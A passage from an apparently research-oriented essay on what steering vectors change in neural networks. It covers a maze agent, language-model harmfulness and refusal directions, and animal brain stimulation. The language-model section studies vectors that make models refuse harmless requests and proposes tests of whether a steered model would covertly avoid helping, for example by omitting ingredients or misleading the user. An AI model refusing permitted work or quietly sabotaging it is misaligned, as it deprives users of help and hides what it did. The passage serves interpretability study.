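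The researchers then added the same number to every activation in a layer. In the formula h′ = h + αv, this makes v a list of ones. In a late convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate, although at the largest offsets it more often collected nothing. Steering with vectors like those of Mini and colleagues gave much less precise control.

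The offset is the same number at every place and in every channel, so it contains no information about keys or colours. Whatever sends the agent to the green key must already be in the network. Before we can say that the agent has several goals and that the offset selects one, we need to know what the offset changes in the network to make the agent go there.

One clue comes from a T-shaped maze, where the researchers put each of the four items in turn at the end of the same arm and recorded the activations as the agent made the same moves. The same channels responded to all four items, whereas the mouse's network had dedicated channels for cheese. A channel's average activation rose and fell in almost the same way whichever item was there (the average correlation in the late layer was 0.93), but it was higher for some items than for others. So the overall level of activity in this network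 carries information that an offset would disturb.

### A later stage of the game

At the start of a level, some channels have strongly negative activations along the parts of the maze where the agent still has to go. When the agent collects an item, the activations around it jump to nearly zero. In one channel of the late layer, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 as the agent collected the items.

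The researchers use this to explain the green key. Adding a positive number everywhere makes the activations resemble those of a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. The offset that worked best for green, 4.8, is also about the right size. If the three keys account for the whole rise of 11.8 in that channel, each adds about 3.9 on average. The comparison is rough because it uses one channel and the offset shifts all of them.

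If the researchers are right, an agent that walks past the blue key to the green one may have the same goals as before but a false estimate of what it has already done, like a cook who still wants salt in the soup but doesn't add any because she thinks she already has. A network like this has no memory of its earlier moves, so it has to work out its progress from the current picture. The false estimate would therefore amount to failing to register that the blue key is still there, which is close to what happened to the agent that stopped seeing buzzsaws.

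The researchers also trained linear probes to predict which item was the current target. In a middle layer, these were 99.3% accurate, while probes for the direction of the next move were 63.6% accurate. The post calls this part of the processing "goal identification". But the agent nearly always collects the items in the same order, so its current target is nearly always the first item in that order still in the maze. A probe that predicts "green is next" could be detecting that blue is gone and green isn't. The two go together, as redness and ripeness did in the first variety of apple, so high accuracy doesn't show which one the probe detects.

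A level with locks might test the false-estimate explanation, that the offset makes the agent treat the blue key as already collected. Suppose the green key is behind the blue lock, and the experimenter adds the offset that favours green. An agent that treats the blue key as collected should go to the lock without it, whereas an agent that has the green key as its goal and can plan should fetch the blue key first to open the lock. Simple attraction to the green key would also lead the agent to the lock, so only a detour for the blue key would be informative. The detour would count against the false-estimate explanation, as long as the same offset still made the agent choose green over blue when both were in the open. The offset results all come from the cross-shaped maze, which has no locks.

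The red key fits the explanation less well. Subtracting a number should make the game seem to be at an earlier stage, but the blue key is already first, so the agent should keep choosing it. The researchers are unsure why it chooses red instead, and suggest there may be some kind of "wraparound". If the stage explanation were complete, steering toward red should have worked best at a positive offset about twice as large as the one for green, because both other keys would then seem to be gone.

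The results for an earlier layer look more orderly, because the later item needed a larger offset. An offset of +0.30 made the agent choose the red key 75% of the time, and an offset of +0.40 raised the gem's share to 12.2%. But the researchers found it difficult to predict which item an offset would lead to. This shouldn't have been difficult if offsets simply moved the agent forwards or backwards through the game.

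Another possibility, which the researchers don't discuss, is that the offset makes the agent mistake one key for another. If the network uses the level of activity to identify the key it is looking at, an offset could make the green key look like the blue one, and the agent would go to it while still seeking the blue key. An offset in the other direction could make the red key look blue, which would explain why red needs a negative number. This would require the normal level for blue to lie between a lower level for green and a higher one for red. The recordings from the T-shaped maze could show whether it does.

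Offsets in the first layer sent the agent to the gem most often, succeeding 50% of the time. The researchers suggest that changing the network so early bypasses the order it learned. Probes on the whole layer couldn't predict the current target, although some of its channels detected particular items with over 90% accuracy. An offset there seems more likely to change which items the network detects than to replace a stored target.

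### Clearing part of the map

The negative activations have a clearer effect. In the cross-shaped maze, the researchers clamped these activations to zero in three regions and left the fourth alone. The walls and items stayed where they were, and the agent could still walk anywhere, but in every test it went to the fourth region. In one case it turned away from the blue key and took the green one.

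When the researchers shuffled the items between the arms, the agent still avoided the clamped regions, whatever was in them. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to cause this avoidance every time, and leaving out one of the 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%. Most of these results come from one saved version of the network. The same spatial pattern appeared in versions from other points in training, but the roles of individual channels differed.

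The post describes the negative activations both as marking places to visit and as suppressing objectives that come later. If they suppressed an objective, removing them should have made the agent more likely to pursue it. In the test, the agent stayed away instead, so they are better described as marking places still to be visited.

Such marks could still be a record of what remains, like the detective's list, or a list of errands, like the shopper's. The marks fade when the agent collects an item, but this doesn't distinguish the two, since a desire to get the blue key would end at the same moment as a record that the key was still outstanding. The marks may well be both at once, like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. The shuffling is evidence against one version of the desire reading, in which these channels specify a particular item as the outcome, because clamping them affects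 a place and not a kind of key.

The marks also show that the offset only crudely imitates a later stage. When the agent actually collects the blue key, the marks around that key fade and the others remain, whereas an offset shifts all of them by the same amount. It reproduces the average level of a later stage but not the pattern, and according to the post, it may not engage the pathway the network normally uses to select a target.

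The researchers are more cautious still about a third kind of intervention, in which they clamped one channel at one location to a chosen value. Different ranges of values sent the agent to different items, but most of the values that worked were more extreme than 99.9% of normal activations. They take these results to show what the network's weights can be made to do, and rely more on clamping to zero, because zero is a normal value.

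### Outside the normal range

Values that are each normal can combine into an abnormal state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a layer has two activations, and its normal states fill a circle of radius r around (0, 0). Both (r, 0) and (0, r) are normal. But if we combine the first value of (r, 0) with the second value of (0, r), we get (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. Similarly, a cleared region is normal once the agent has collected the key there, but it may not be normal while the key is still in the picture.

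Grant and colleagues also tested three common ways of intervening on language models, including adding the difference between two averages. All three produced activations that differed from normal ones by more than normal samples differ from each other. Some of these differences are harmless because the later layers don't respond to them or because they are too small to affect what the network does. The harmful ones activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive in normal states of the relevant kind but affect the output when an intervention turns them on.

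Their example is a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It has four activations, (a, b, c, d), which feed into three units:

unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5

unit 2 = b − 0.5

unit 3 = a + b − c − d

Each unit replaces a negative result with zero. The network adds the outputs of the three units and outputs A if the total is above zero. The steering vector, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), is the average of the two A states minus the average of the two B states.

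| State | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes the answer from B to A in both cases. In the first case it works only through unit 3, which no normal state activates. In the second it works through unit 1, which also produces the answer for one of the normal A states. Someone who looked only at the answers would think that the vector had supplied what normally makes the network answer A, and in the first case they would be wrong.

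To confirm the diagnosis, Grant and colleagues move the steered state to the nearest point between the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The total there is 0, so the answer goes back to B. This check is too strict, because it also moves the second steered state to that point and removes its effect, although that state never used the hidden pathway. The network doesn't classify the point as A even though it is halfway between two real A states. Grant and colleagues also recommend checking whether steering has activated any unit that is silent in normal A states, and this check separates the two cases correctly.

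A hidden pathway can also affect the output only in some situations. In an extension of the example, the network can give a third answer, C, which depends on unit 3 and on a number supplied by the context. If that number is 0, the network answers A for the steered first B, as intended. If it is 0.9, the extra 0.5 from unit 3 changes the answer to C, though the network would not answer C for any of the four normal states in that context. So a steered agent that behaves sensibly in every maze the researchers tried could still behave strangely in others.

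The vector still changes the output. Hot-wiring a car also starts the engine, but it doesn't show us how the ignition key works. If a steering vector works only through a hidden pathway, both the desire reading and the world-model reading are wrong about the unsteered network, because the vector doesn't imitate any state the network enters on its own.

### Different vectors with the same effect

A vector that stays well within the normal range can still mislead us about which of the network's variables matters. In the imaginary maze network at the start, subtracting (1, 1) from the activations (2, 5) turned the mouse right by lowering their sum from 7 to 5. Subtracting (2, 0) or (0, 2) would also have lowered the sum to 5, even though these two vectors are at right angles to each other. If the first activation represented the likelihood of cheese on the left and the second represented the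 mouse's hunger, subtracting (2, 0) would change a belief and subtracting (0, 2) would change a desire, but the mouse would turn right in either case.

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that this problem is general. When a researcher intervenes on a single layer, many different vectors produce the same behaviour, so the researcher can't tell from the behaviour which of them the network uses. Tests on several models and traits support this, with orthogonal perturbations achieving 95–100% of the original steering effect. In the toy network, adding the orthogonal perturbation (1, −1) to (1, 1) gives (2, 0), which steers the mouse just as well.

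This undermines the inference from "v works" to "v is the direction that encodes the goal". It matters less when a researcher has another reason to choose v. Mini and colleagues, for instance, computed the cheese vector from two pictures rather than picking it for its effect, so they knew where it came from, even though other vectors might have steered the mouse equally well. The problem is worse for the key-collecting agent, because its offset changes every activation in a layer and we can't tell from the result which of those changes were needed.

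The same paper identifies assumptions that would let researchers recover a unique vector, including statistical independence, sparsity, and consistency across layers and environments. In the toy network, sparsity means preferring vectors that change few activations, which would rule out (1, 1) but wouldn't decide between (2, 0) and (0, 2). A second environment with a side bet like the constructed agent's would be more useful, because subtracting (2, 0) would change how the mouse bet and subtracting (0, 2) wouldn't.

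Another approach is to look inside the vector for the concept it supposedly encodes, as Shukla did with sparse autoencoders in *Behavior Is Not Representation*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large stock, in the hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing. If a steering vector really encodes a concept, decomposing it into features should turn up that concept's feature more often than chance would.

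Shukla tested 950 concepts, using four ways of making steering vectors and five layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B-IT. The feature for the concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors calculated by a fixed formula seemed to line up with features, but mostly with those for formatting and syntax. Vectors tuned by gradient training had the largest effects on behaviour, yet they were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts.

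We might expect the last result, a low recovery rate, if training a vector for its effect finds any direction that produces the right output, whether or not the model normally uses it. The result makes a vector's success in steering a poor guide to its content. But we would also see a low recovery rate if the autoencoder had divided up the activations badly, or if the model spread a concept over many features.

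The key-collecting agent shows how this could happen. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two of its layers, and these preserved nearly all of its performance at the game, but they didn't find a separate feature for each item. The features differed in level between items much as the original channels had, and clamping a single feature could send the agent to several items depending on the value. Shukla's test could fail on a vector for the green key simply because there was no green-key feature to find, even if the vector changed exactly what the network uses to tell the keys apart.

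### Copying activations from a later stage

A defender of steering can reply that these are problems with badly chosen interventions. If researchers use activations that the network itself produces in a situation that differs only in the respect they care about, they have much less reason to worry about extreme values or hidden pathways. Grant and colleagues offer some support for this. They took a method that learns which directions in a language model's activations to swap between inputs, and added a penalty for producing activations far from the normal ones with the same content. A small penalty brought the altered activations closer to normal without making the method less accurate. But they admit they have no reliable way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

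Resampling would be the natural choice for the key-collecting agent. The experimenter would show the network the cross-shaped maze twice, once with all four items and once without the blue key. While the network processed the first picture, the experimenter would replace the values of the 13 channels that were enough for the clamping test with their values from the second picture. If the agent then walked past the blue key to the green one, those channels would be redirecting it with values they take in ordinary play.

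Mixing 13 channels from one picture with 19 from another could still produce an abnormal combination, as in the circle, so the experimenter should check whether normally silent units become active. Copying all 32 channels would remove that risk but make the experiment pointless, because the later layers would receive exactly what they receive when there is no blue key and would respond the same way.

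If the experiment worked, it would be good evidence that steering can use the network's own mechanism, but it wouldn't show whether that mechanism is more like a belief or a desire. The copied values come from a picture with no blue key, so they could carry the information that the blue key is gone, the instruction to go for the green one, or both.

To tell these two readings apart, we need cases where the same items are present but the agent pursues a different one. The unsteered agent may already provide some, because it didn't take the blue key first in 7% of trials in the cross-shaped maze. Researchers could pick out the trials in which it went for the green key and compare the 13 channels with those from similar mazes where it went for the blue key. If the channels were the same in both, they would reflect what was left in the maze, and something else would determine which key the agent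 chose. If they looked like those of a later stage whenever the agent went for the green key, either reading could still be right, since the agent might have chosen that key because it had failed to register the blue one.

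## Language models: one vector for judging harm, another for refusing

Researchers could only watch where the key-collecting agent went and infer from that whether it had registered the blue key. A language model can answer questions, so researchers can steer it and then ask it about the situation it faces. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* with two vectors, either of which makes a model refuse harmless requests.

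### Two places in a prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at every layer. In a chat model, a few extra tokens usually follow the user's request to mark that the user has finished and the model should reply. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last of the extra tokens, where the prompt ends. The model has received the entire request by either point.

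Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, which makes harm and refusal hard to separate, so the researchers looked at the models' mistakes. When a model refused a harmless request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmless requests, but its activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for refused harmful requests. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request and those for accepted requests at the end of the prompt. This suggests that the activations reflect harm at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt.

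Zhao and colleagues give a counterargument themselves. The activations at the end of the prompt might also reflect harm, and the model might have misjudged these particular requests. It would then refuse a harmless request because it had wrongly come to treat it as harmful. Observation can't exclude this, so they turned to steering, with two vectors:

harmfulness direction = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless), at the end of the request

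refusal direction = mean(refused) − mean(accepted), at the end of the prompt

Researchers often call such vectors directions because they set each vector's strength separately. In Qwen2, Llama2 and Llama3, adding either vector made the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry".

The two vectors point in different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is only about 0.1 in Llama2. But even vectors at right angles can have the same effect, as in the imaginary maze network. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives another reason for caution about this comparison, which is that activations at the end of the prompt vary along far fewer dimensions than those within the request, so we should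 expect vectors from the two places to look unrelated.

Reblitz-Richardson instead compared a vector for refusing with a vector for moral disapproval, both taken from the end of the prompt. Their cosine similarity was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama-3.1 and 0.32 in Qwen2.5. Unrelated vectors could easily have cosines this large in so few dimensions, so these values don't establish a link between refusing and disapproving, or rule one out.

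There is better evidence about the order in which harm and refusal appear. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which the signal separating harmful from harmless requests was clearest at layer 9. The change that accompanies refusal kept growing into the late layers and was nearly at right angles to the harm signal throughout. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson also copied parts of the activations for one request into the processing of a closely matched request. Copying a single harm signal affected refusal about as much as copying a wider set of moral signals, although most of what determines refusal lay outside both.

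If the model's judgment of harm feeds into refusal in this way, adding the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse indirectly. The model represents the request as harmful, and the later layers respond as they normally would. The refusal direction would act at a later step.

### The reply inversion task

Counting refusals can't distinguish the vectors, since both produce them. Zhao and colleagues needed a situation in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would lead to different words. Their "reply inversion task" works like this:

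1. Put the request into a sentence such as "User wants to make a cake" and add the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?"
2. Tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model answers "No" for a cake and "Certainly" for a bomb.
3. Add the harmfulness direction and ask about the cake again. The answer changes to "Certainly".
4. Add the refusal direction instead. The answer generally stays at "No".
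5. Ask about the bomb while subtracting the harmfulness direction. The answer changes from "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction also changes it to "No".

The second step inverts the model's usual reply. A model that judges a request harmful would normally begin with a word such as "Sorry", but here it has to use a word that normally signals agreement.

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model reply "Sorry" when someone asks how to make a cake, and "Certainly" when someone asks whether making one could cause harm. Both replies make sense if the vector makes the model represent the cake as harmful, which is the world-model reading. The question about harm gives the model a second use for that belief, as the side bet did for the constructed agent. A vector that promoted particular words, as on the action reading, wouldn't produce both replies. Neither would a vector that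 gave the model a stronger goal of avoiding harm, because that wouldn't make it represent cakes as harmful.

A vector that reversed the model's behavior could also produce both replies. To rule this out, an experimenter could add the harmfulness direction while asking about the bomb. If the vector makes the model judge the bomb even more harmful, the model should still answer "Certainly", but if the vector reverses its answers, it should say "No". The experimenter could also ask unrelated questions, such as whether making a cake requires an oven, which the steered model should answer as before if the vector changes only its judgment of harm.

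"Harm" is also partly an evaluative word. Someone who comes to detest sugar may call a cake harmful without learning anything new about what cakes do. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with "better" and "worse", which in a steered model's answers could refer to outcomes in the world or to the model's own preferences. Asking the model about concrete consequences would be safer, for instance whether someone who followed the instructions could end up in hospital.

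The questions put to a steered model should still be about the request, not about general knowledge. In one experiment in *The Pain Axis*, steering made a model with 32 billion parameters choose harmful options over harmless ones, while its factual recall stayed intact. This is good evidence that the vector hadn't scrambled the model, but the model could still have misjudged which options were harmful.

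### Two ways to take "No"

The cake question is much less informative for the refusal direction, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that might appear in a refusal. If the vector strongly promotes "No", the answer will stay the same even if the model's judgement of the cake has changed.

A reader called jamies raised a related problem on the forum LessWrong. Zhao and colleagues counted phrases such as "Sorry" as refusals in their first steering experiment, but in the inversion task they counted the answer "No". According to jamies, a true refusal would be declining to answer the question, not answering "No". If the vector mostly produced "No", it arguably failed to make the model refuse, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all.

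Zhao confirmed that the refusal rate in the inversion task was the rate of "No" answers. The team hypothesized that models learn in training to turn down requests with certain tokens, and that the refusal direction mostly carries the signal for producing those tokens. "Refusal" was mainly a functional name for it. The effect might be shallower than the true refusal jamies had in mind, and it would be interesting to find out whether language models have a concept of declining to answer or whether, for them, refusing is only producing such tokens.

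This reply largely accepts the interpretation of the refusal direction as an action, and the answers about the bomb support that interpretation. The table shows what we should expect if the vector did each of four things, depending on whether "Certainly" and "No" are sincere or deliberately false answers to the question.

| Effect of the refusal direction | Cake | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Makes requests seem harmful | Certainly | Certainly |
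| Makes the model want to mislead the user | Certainly | No |
| Makes the model less willing to carry out requests, but not to answer questions about them | No | Certainly |
| Promotes words such as "No" | No | No |
| Reported answer | No | No |

The first row is the counterargument about misjudged requests, and the answers about the bomb and the cake both count against it. A vector that made requests seem harmful shouldn't make the model deny that a bomb could cause harm. The second row matters because giving false answers is one way of being unhelpful, but a model that did this would have to say that the cake was dangerous.

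This reading of the table assumes that "No" is an answer to the question, but it could also be a refusal to answer. If steering made the model decline every question, the model might pick "No" because it was the only available word that expressed refusal. It would then say "No" to both the cake question and the bomb question.

Changing the answer words to "harmful" and "harmless" would help separate these possibilities. If the refusal direction only promotes words like "No", it should have little effect on this choice, and the model should call the bomb harmful. If the direction gives the model a goal of declining, the model might ignore both options and say that it can't answer. When jamies asked what would happen without prescribed answers, Zhao thought the results would be mixed, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining, and sometimes still answering something like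 "No".

The inversion task also tests only one belief, whether a request is harmful. People turn down requests they consider harmless because they think the rules forbid them or that they lack the skill, and the refusal direction could carry information of this kind. Some evidence suggests that it doesn't carry a general moral verdict. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction in OLMo-3, the model's score for moral judgement hardly changed, at 0.73 in one condition and 0.75 in the other. But a model can represent a cake recipe as harmless and morally fine, and still represent it as something it isn't allowed to give out.

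### Refusing and producing refusal words

A waiter can say "I'm afraid not" and still bring the dish, or can refuse to serve it by saying "Certainly" and never bringing it. In chat models, refusal phrases and actual refusals usually occur together, because training teaches the models to turn requests down in a few set ways.

Some vectors do seem to be mainly about wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a direction in a late layer of Qwen3-1.7B that separates cases where the model declines to answer from those where it answers wrongly. The ten tokens this direction favours most are all versions of "as", and the first different one is "there". The model most often opens a refusal with these words. The paper describes the direction as a late commitment to such an opening, not as a representation of what the model knows. However, this direction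 concerns declining for lack of knowledge, so it is not the vector that Zhao and colleagues studied.

Refusal vectors from earlier layers have broader effects. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) made three vectors for Qwen3-4B, each from a different kind of question pair with a shared template. One pair asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that shows which version is meant. Another asks who wrote a real novel or an invented one. The third kind pairs a harmful instruction with a harmless one. Adding a vector made from one kind of pair also changed how often the model declined in the other two. A second language model judged whether each reply was a refusal, so the measure didn't rely on counting stock phrases.

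The three vectors therefore seem to share a component for declining to answer, whatever the reason. This component is more than a preference for the word "Sorry", but it could still be a tendency to produce a certain kind of reply rather than a goal. The judge counted only replies that declined to answer, so it would have missed a fluent but unhelpful one, such as a cake recipe that left out the flour.

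Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found something similar with eleven vectors, each from a different category of request that a model might refuse, in one case wrongly. Adding any of them made refusals more common at broadly similar rates, but some replies cited a policy, others asked for missing information, and others gently deflected the request. These differences came from the choice of vector, so they don't show the flexibility we expect of a desire. If a single vector gave the model the aim of not helping, we would expect the model to change its methods when circumstances changed, even if the vector stayed the same.

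Refusal vectors work through a complicated route, but that doesn't settle whether they encode a goal either, since a command to move an arm also passes through several stages before it reaches a muscle. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced the effects of refusal vectors through three models. In Gemma 2 2B, about 10% of the connections from the steered layer onwards were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. Many of the important connections led into later processing rather than straight to the output, so the vector doesn't just raise the scores of refusal words directly.

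This evidence supports the claim that the refusal direction encodes an action, but not that it encodes a desire. The action may be as specific as saying "No" or as general as declining, but nobody has shown that the vector makes a model pursue not helping as a goal.

### Taking the refusal words away

An experimenter could test whether the refusal vector encodes a goal by adding it to the model's activations, asking for a cake recipe, and blocking the model's usual refusals. The refusals could be blocked by setting the probability of their opening words to zero at every token. If the vector only promotes those words, the model should produce a near-synonym such as "Regrettably" or write an ordinary recipe. If it gives the model the aim of not helping, the model should find another way to avoid helping. It might change the subject, ask one unnecessary question after another, or give a recipe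 that omits the flour.

Steering with a random vector of the same size would show how much of any bad baking advice is due to disruption. Steering with the harmfulness direction would also be a useful comparison. A model that judges the cake to be dangerous has a reason not to help, so it should look for another way of not helping when it can't refuse in the usual way. If it writes a good recipe, perhaps it never learned one, and a good recipe under the refusal direction would then tell us little. A model that reasons in writing before it replies may be a better subject, since finding a substitute for refusing can take planning. Itai and colleagues found that steering had nearly the same pattern of effects on Qwen3-4B whether or not it reasoned first.

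The opposite experiment is to give the model a task that calls for refusal words, such as writing a short note to turn down a party invitation. If a vector that promotes refusal words has any effect here, it should make the task easier, and the note may be unusually firm. A vector that gives the model the goal of not helping should make it withhold the note. The two effects would be easy to tell apart, because the first would produce a note such as "I'm sorry, I can't come on Saturday" and the second would produce a reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

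Even a model that left out the flour and withheld the note might do so because it believes its rules forbid it to help. The experimenter should also ask the steered model whether it is allowed to give out cake recipes and whether it knows how to make a cake, using answer words that don't resemble agreement or refusal. If steering doesn't change those answers and the model still finds ways not to help, it becomes much more plausible that the vector encodes a desire not to help.

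## Stimulating the brains of animals: perception, hunger and the devaluation test

Neuroscientists have been changing animals' behavior by stimulating their brains for decades, and they also have to work out which mental state they have changed. In two of their best-known experiments, stimulating certain neurons seems to change what monkeys see in one case and what mice want in the other. Researchers interpret the two cases differently mostly because of the results of other tasks they gave the animals.

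### Adding motion to a monkey's view

In the middle temporal area (MT) of a monkey's visual cortex, more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to the direction in which something moves. Neighbouring neurons usually share a preferred direction, the one that makes them fire most, so a weak current can strengthen the signal for a single direction. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes an experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome used such a current to try to change monkeys' judgements of motion.

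A monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while a patch of dots appeared elsewhere on the screen. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest jumped at random. After a second or two the dots disappeared and two lights came on, one for each direction. The monkey got a drink if it looked at the light that matched the direction of the moving dots. On a randomly chosen half of the trials, the researchers passed a current of 10 microamps through an electrode in MT while the dots were visible.

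The researchers tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it made the monkey choose the neurons' preferred direction more often. They measured the effect as the extra percentage of dots that would have to move in that direction to change the choices as much. This was 7.7% in one experiment and 20.1% in another. These are large effects, since in a separate recording session a monkey judged the direction correctly 82% of the time when only 6.1% of the dots moved together.

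Two results suggest that the current did not just make the monkey move its eyes in a particular direction, whatever it saw. First, the positions of the lights varied widely between experiments, and no eye movement was consistently paired with a particular direction of motion. Second, the current had little or no effect when the dots were in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons don't cover. If the current had triggered an eye movement or made the monkey prefer one of the lights, it should have had an effect wherever the dots were.

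Better evidence comes from a version of the task that includes a bet, much like the side bet for the constructed agent. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, sometimes offered two monkeys a third light, which earned them a smaller but certain drink. The monkeys mostly took this sure option when the dots gave only weak evidence of their direction. The current made the monkeys take it less often when the dots moved in the neurons' preferred direction, as if they had become more confident, and more often when the dots moved the other way. Adding real motion to the dots had much the same effects.

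It is hard to explain why the monkeys took the sure option more often if the current only made one of the lights more attractive. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, the sure option is worth 0.7, and a monkey is 80% confident that the dots are moving left. Looking left is worth 0.8, so the monkey looks left. Now the researchers stimulate neurons that prefer rightward motion:

- If this lowers the monkey's confidence in "left" to 60%, looking left is worth 0.6 and the monkey takes the sure option.
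- If it adds a bonus of 0.2 for looking right, looking right is worth 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Looking left is still worth 0.8, so the monkey still looks left.

Making it more attractive to look right can't make the monkey choose the sure option more often. To reproduce all the results without changing what the monkey sees or believes, the current would have to make one light more attractive and the other less attractive by the same amount, and only when the dots were in a certain place. A much simpler explanation is that the current adds to the apparent motion.

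The monkeys also lost drinks by following the current, because Fetsch and colleagues rewarded them for the true direction of the dots. If the current had only confused the monkeys, they could have limited their losses by taking the sure option on stimulated trials, but overall they took it about as often with the current as without. At eight of the sites, the researchers used a current ten times as strong. This made the monkeys worse at the task, and they took the sure option 49% of the time instead of 45%.

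*Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews what patients have reported seeing when researchers stimulated their visual cortex. Stimulating the primary visual cortex makes people see spots of light. One patient saw a "blue, purple colour" when researchers stimulated a site that responded most strongly to that colour. But monkeys can't describe what they see, and apart from some early experiments across the whole cortex, nobody had tested the human counterpart of MT. The monkeys may therefore have seen extra motion or merely judged that there was some, and either would fit the world-model reading.

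The effect of stimulating a neuron can still depend on what the animal stands to gain, even if the neuron carries information about what the animal sees. In *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* (Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues, 2015), monkeys judged which way a cylinder made of dots was turning. Stimulating MT shifted their judgements less when a correct answer would earn a larger drink. The drink was the same size for both directions, so it gave the monkeys no reason to favour either. The researchers think that expecting a larger drink strengthened the signals from the picture, so the current had relatively less influence.

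### Making a well-fed mouse hungry

AgRP neurons are cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, that become more active when an animal goes without food. Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson made these neurons sensitive to light in mice, and found in *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) that activating only 800 of them made the mice eat voraciously within minutes. The effect grew when the researchers activated more neurons, used more frequent pulses or left the light on for longer. The mice ate rather than drank, and they needed no training.

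On a motor reading, the AgRP neurons might just trigger the movements of eating. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* reports a result that counts against this. The researchers held mice's heads still and gave them liquid food. Stimulating the neurons made these mice lick, whereas mice with solid food bite and chew. But both are ways of eating, and a reflex could produce whichever one suits the food.

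A learned action is better evidence, because no eating reflex includes pressing a lever. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, trained mice to press a lever for food pellets, with each pellet requiring more presses than the last. They then stimulated the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice for an hour, stopped, and only then gave the mice the levers. On average, the mice pressed the lever that delivered food 223 times and a lever that delivered nothing 28 times. Without the stimulation, they pressed very little. Because the stimulation had already ended, it can't have been triggering each press.

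The mouse also probably isn't misperceiving something outside its body. If the stimulation made the mouse see food that wasn't there, the mouse should go to that food, not to a lever. A stronger belief that the lever delivers food might increase pressing, but it wouldn't explain why stimulated mice also eat more when food is in front of them.

A change in taste is a more serious possibility. According to *Hypothalamic neuronal circuits regulating hunger-induced taste modification*, hunger increases the preference for sweet tastes, or sensitivity to them, in species from fruit flies to humans. Stimulated mice might therefore keep eating because the food tastes better. But the mice in Chen and colleagues' experiments began eating within seconds of getting food, so a change in taste can't easily explain why they started.

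These results don't rule out that stimulation makes the mouse misperceive the state of its body. AgRP neurons normally respond to hormones that indicate how much energy the body has in reserve. Stimulating them could falsely signal to the rest of the brain that the body needs food, much as the bent thermometer gave the heating system a false reading. The mouse would want food in either case, but the AgRP neurons might cause that desire without encoding it.

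The timing suggests that AgRP neurons cause hunger without encoding it. In a hungry mouse, these neurons become much less active within seconds of the mouse seeing or smelling food, often before the first bite, but the mouse still eats. When Chen and colleagues stimulated the neurons before giving mice food, the mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight, and they ate only modestly less when the food came half an hour after the stimulation. Whatever keeps a mouse wanting food during a meal must therefore lie at least partly outside the AgRP neurons.

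Not all neurons that make animals eat or drink show this persistence. Chen and colleagues also stimulated neurons that make mice thirsty. The mice drank a lot if water was available during the stimulation, but an hour of stimulation before water was available didn't affect how much they drank afterwards.

### Food or relief

A mouse might eat because food has become attractive or because it wants to end an unpleasant feeling, and these are desires for different outcomes. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) provides evidence that the feeling is unpleasant. Mice avoided the activation of their AgRP neurons, and when the researchers inhibited the neurons instead, the mice came to prefer the flavours and places they had experienced during the inhibition. Relief also seems to have lasting effects. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons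 promotes context-specific learning in mice*, researchers inhibited the neurons of fasted mice in a particular place without food, and the mice later ate more there.

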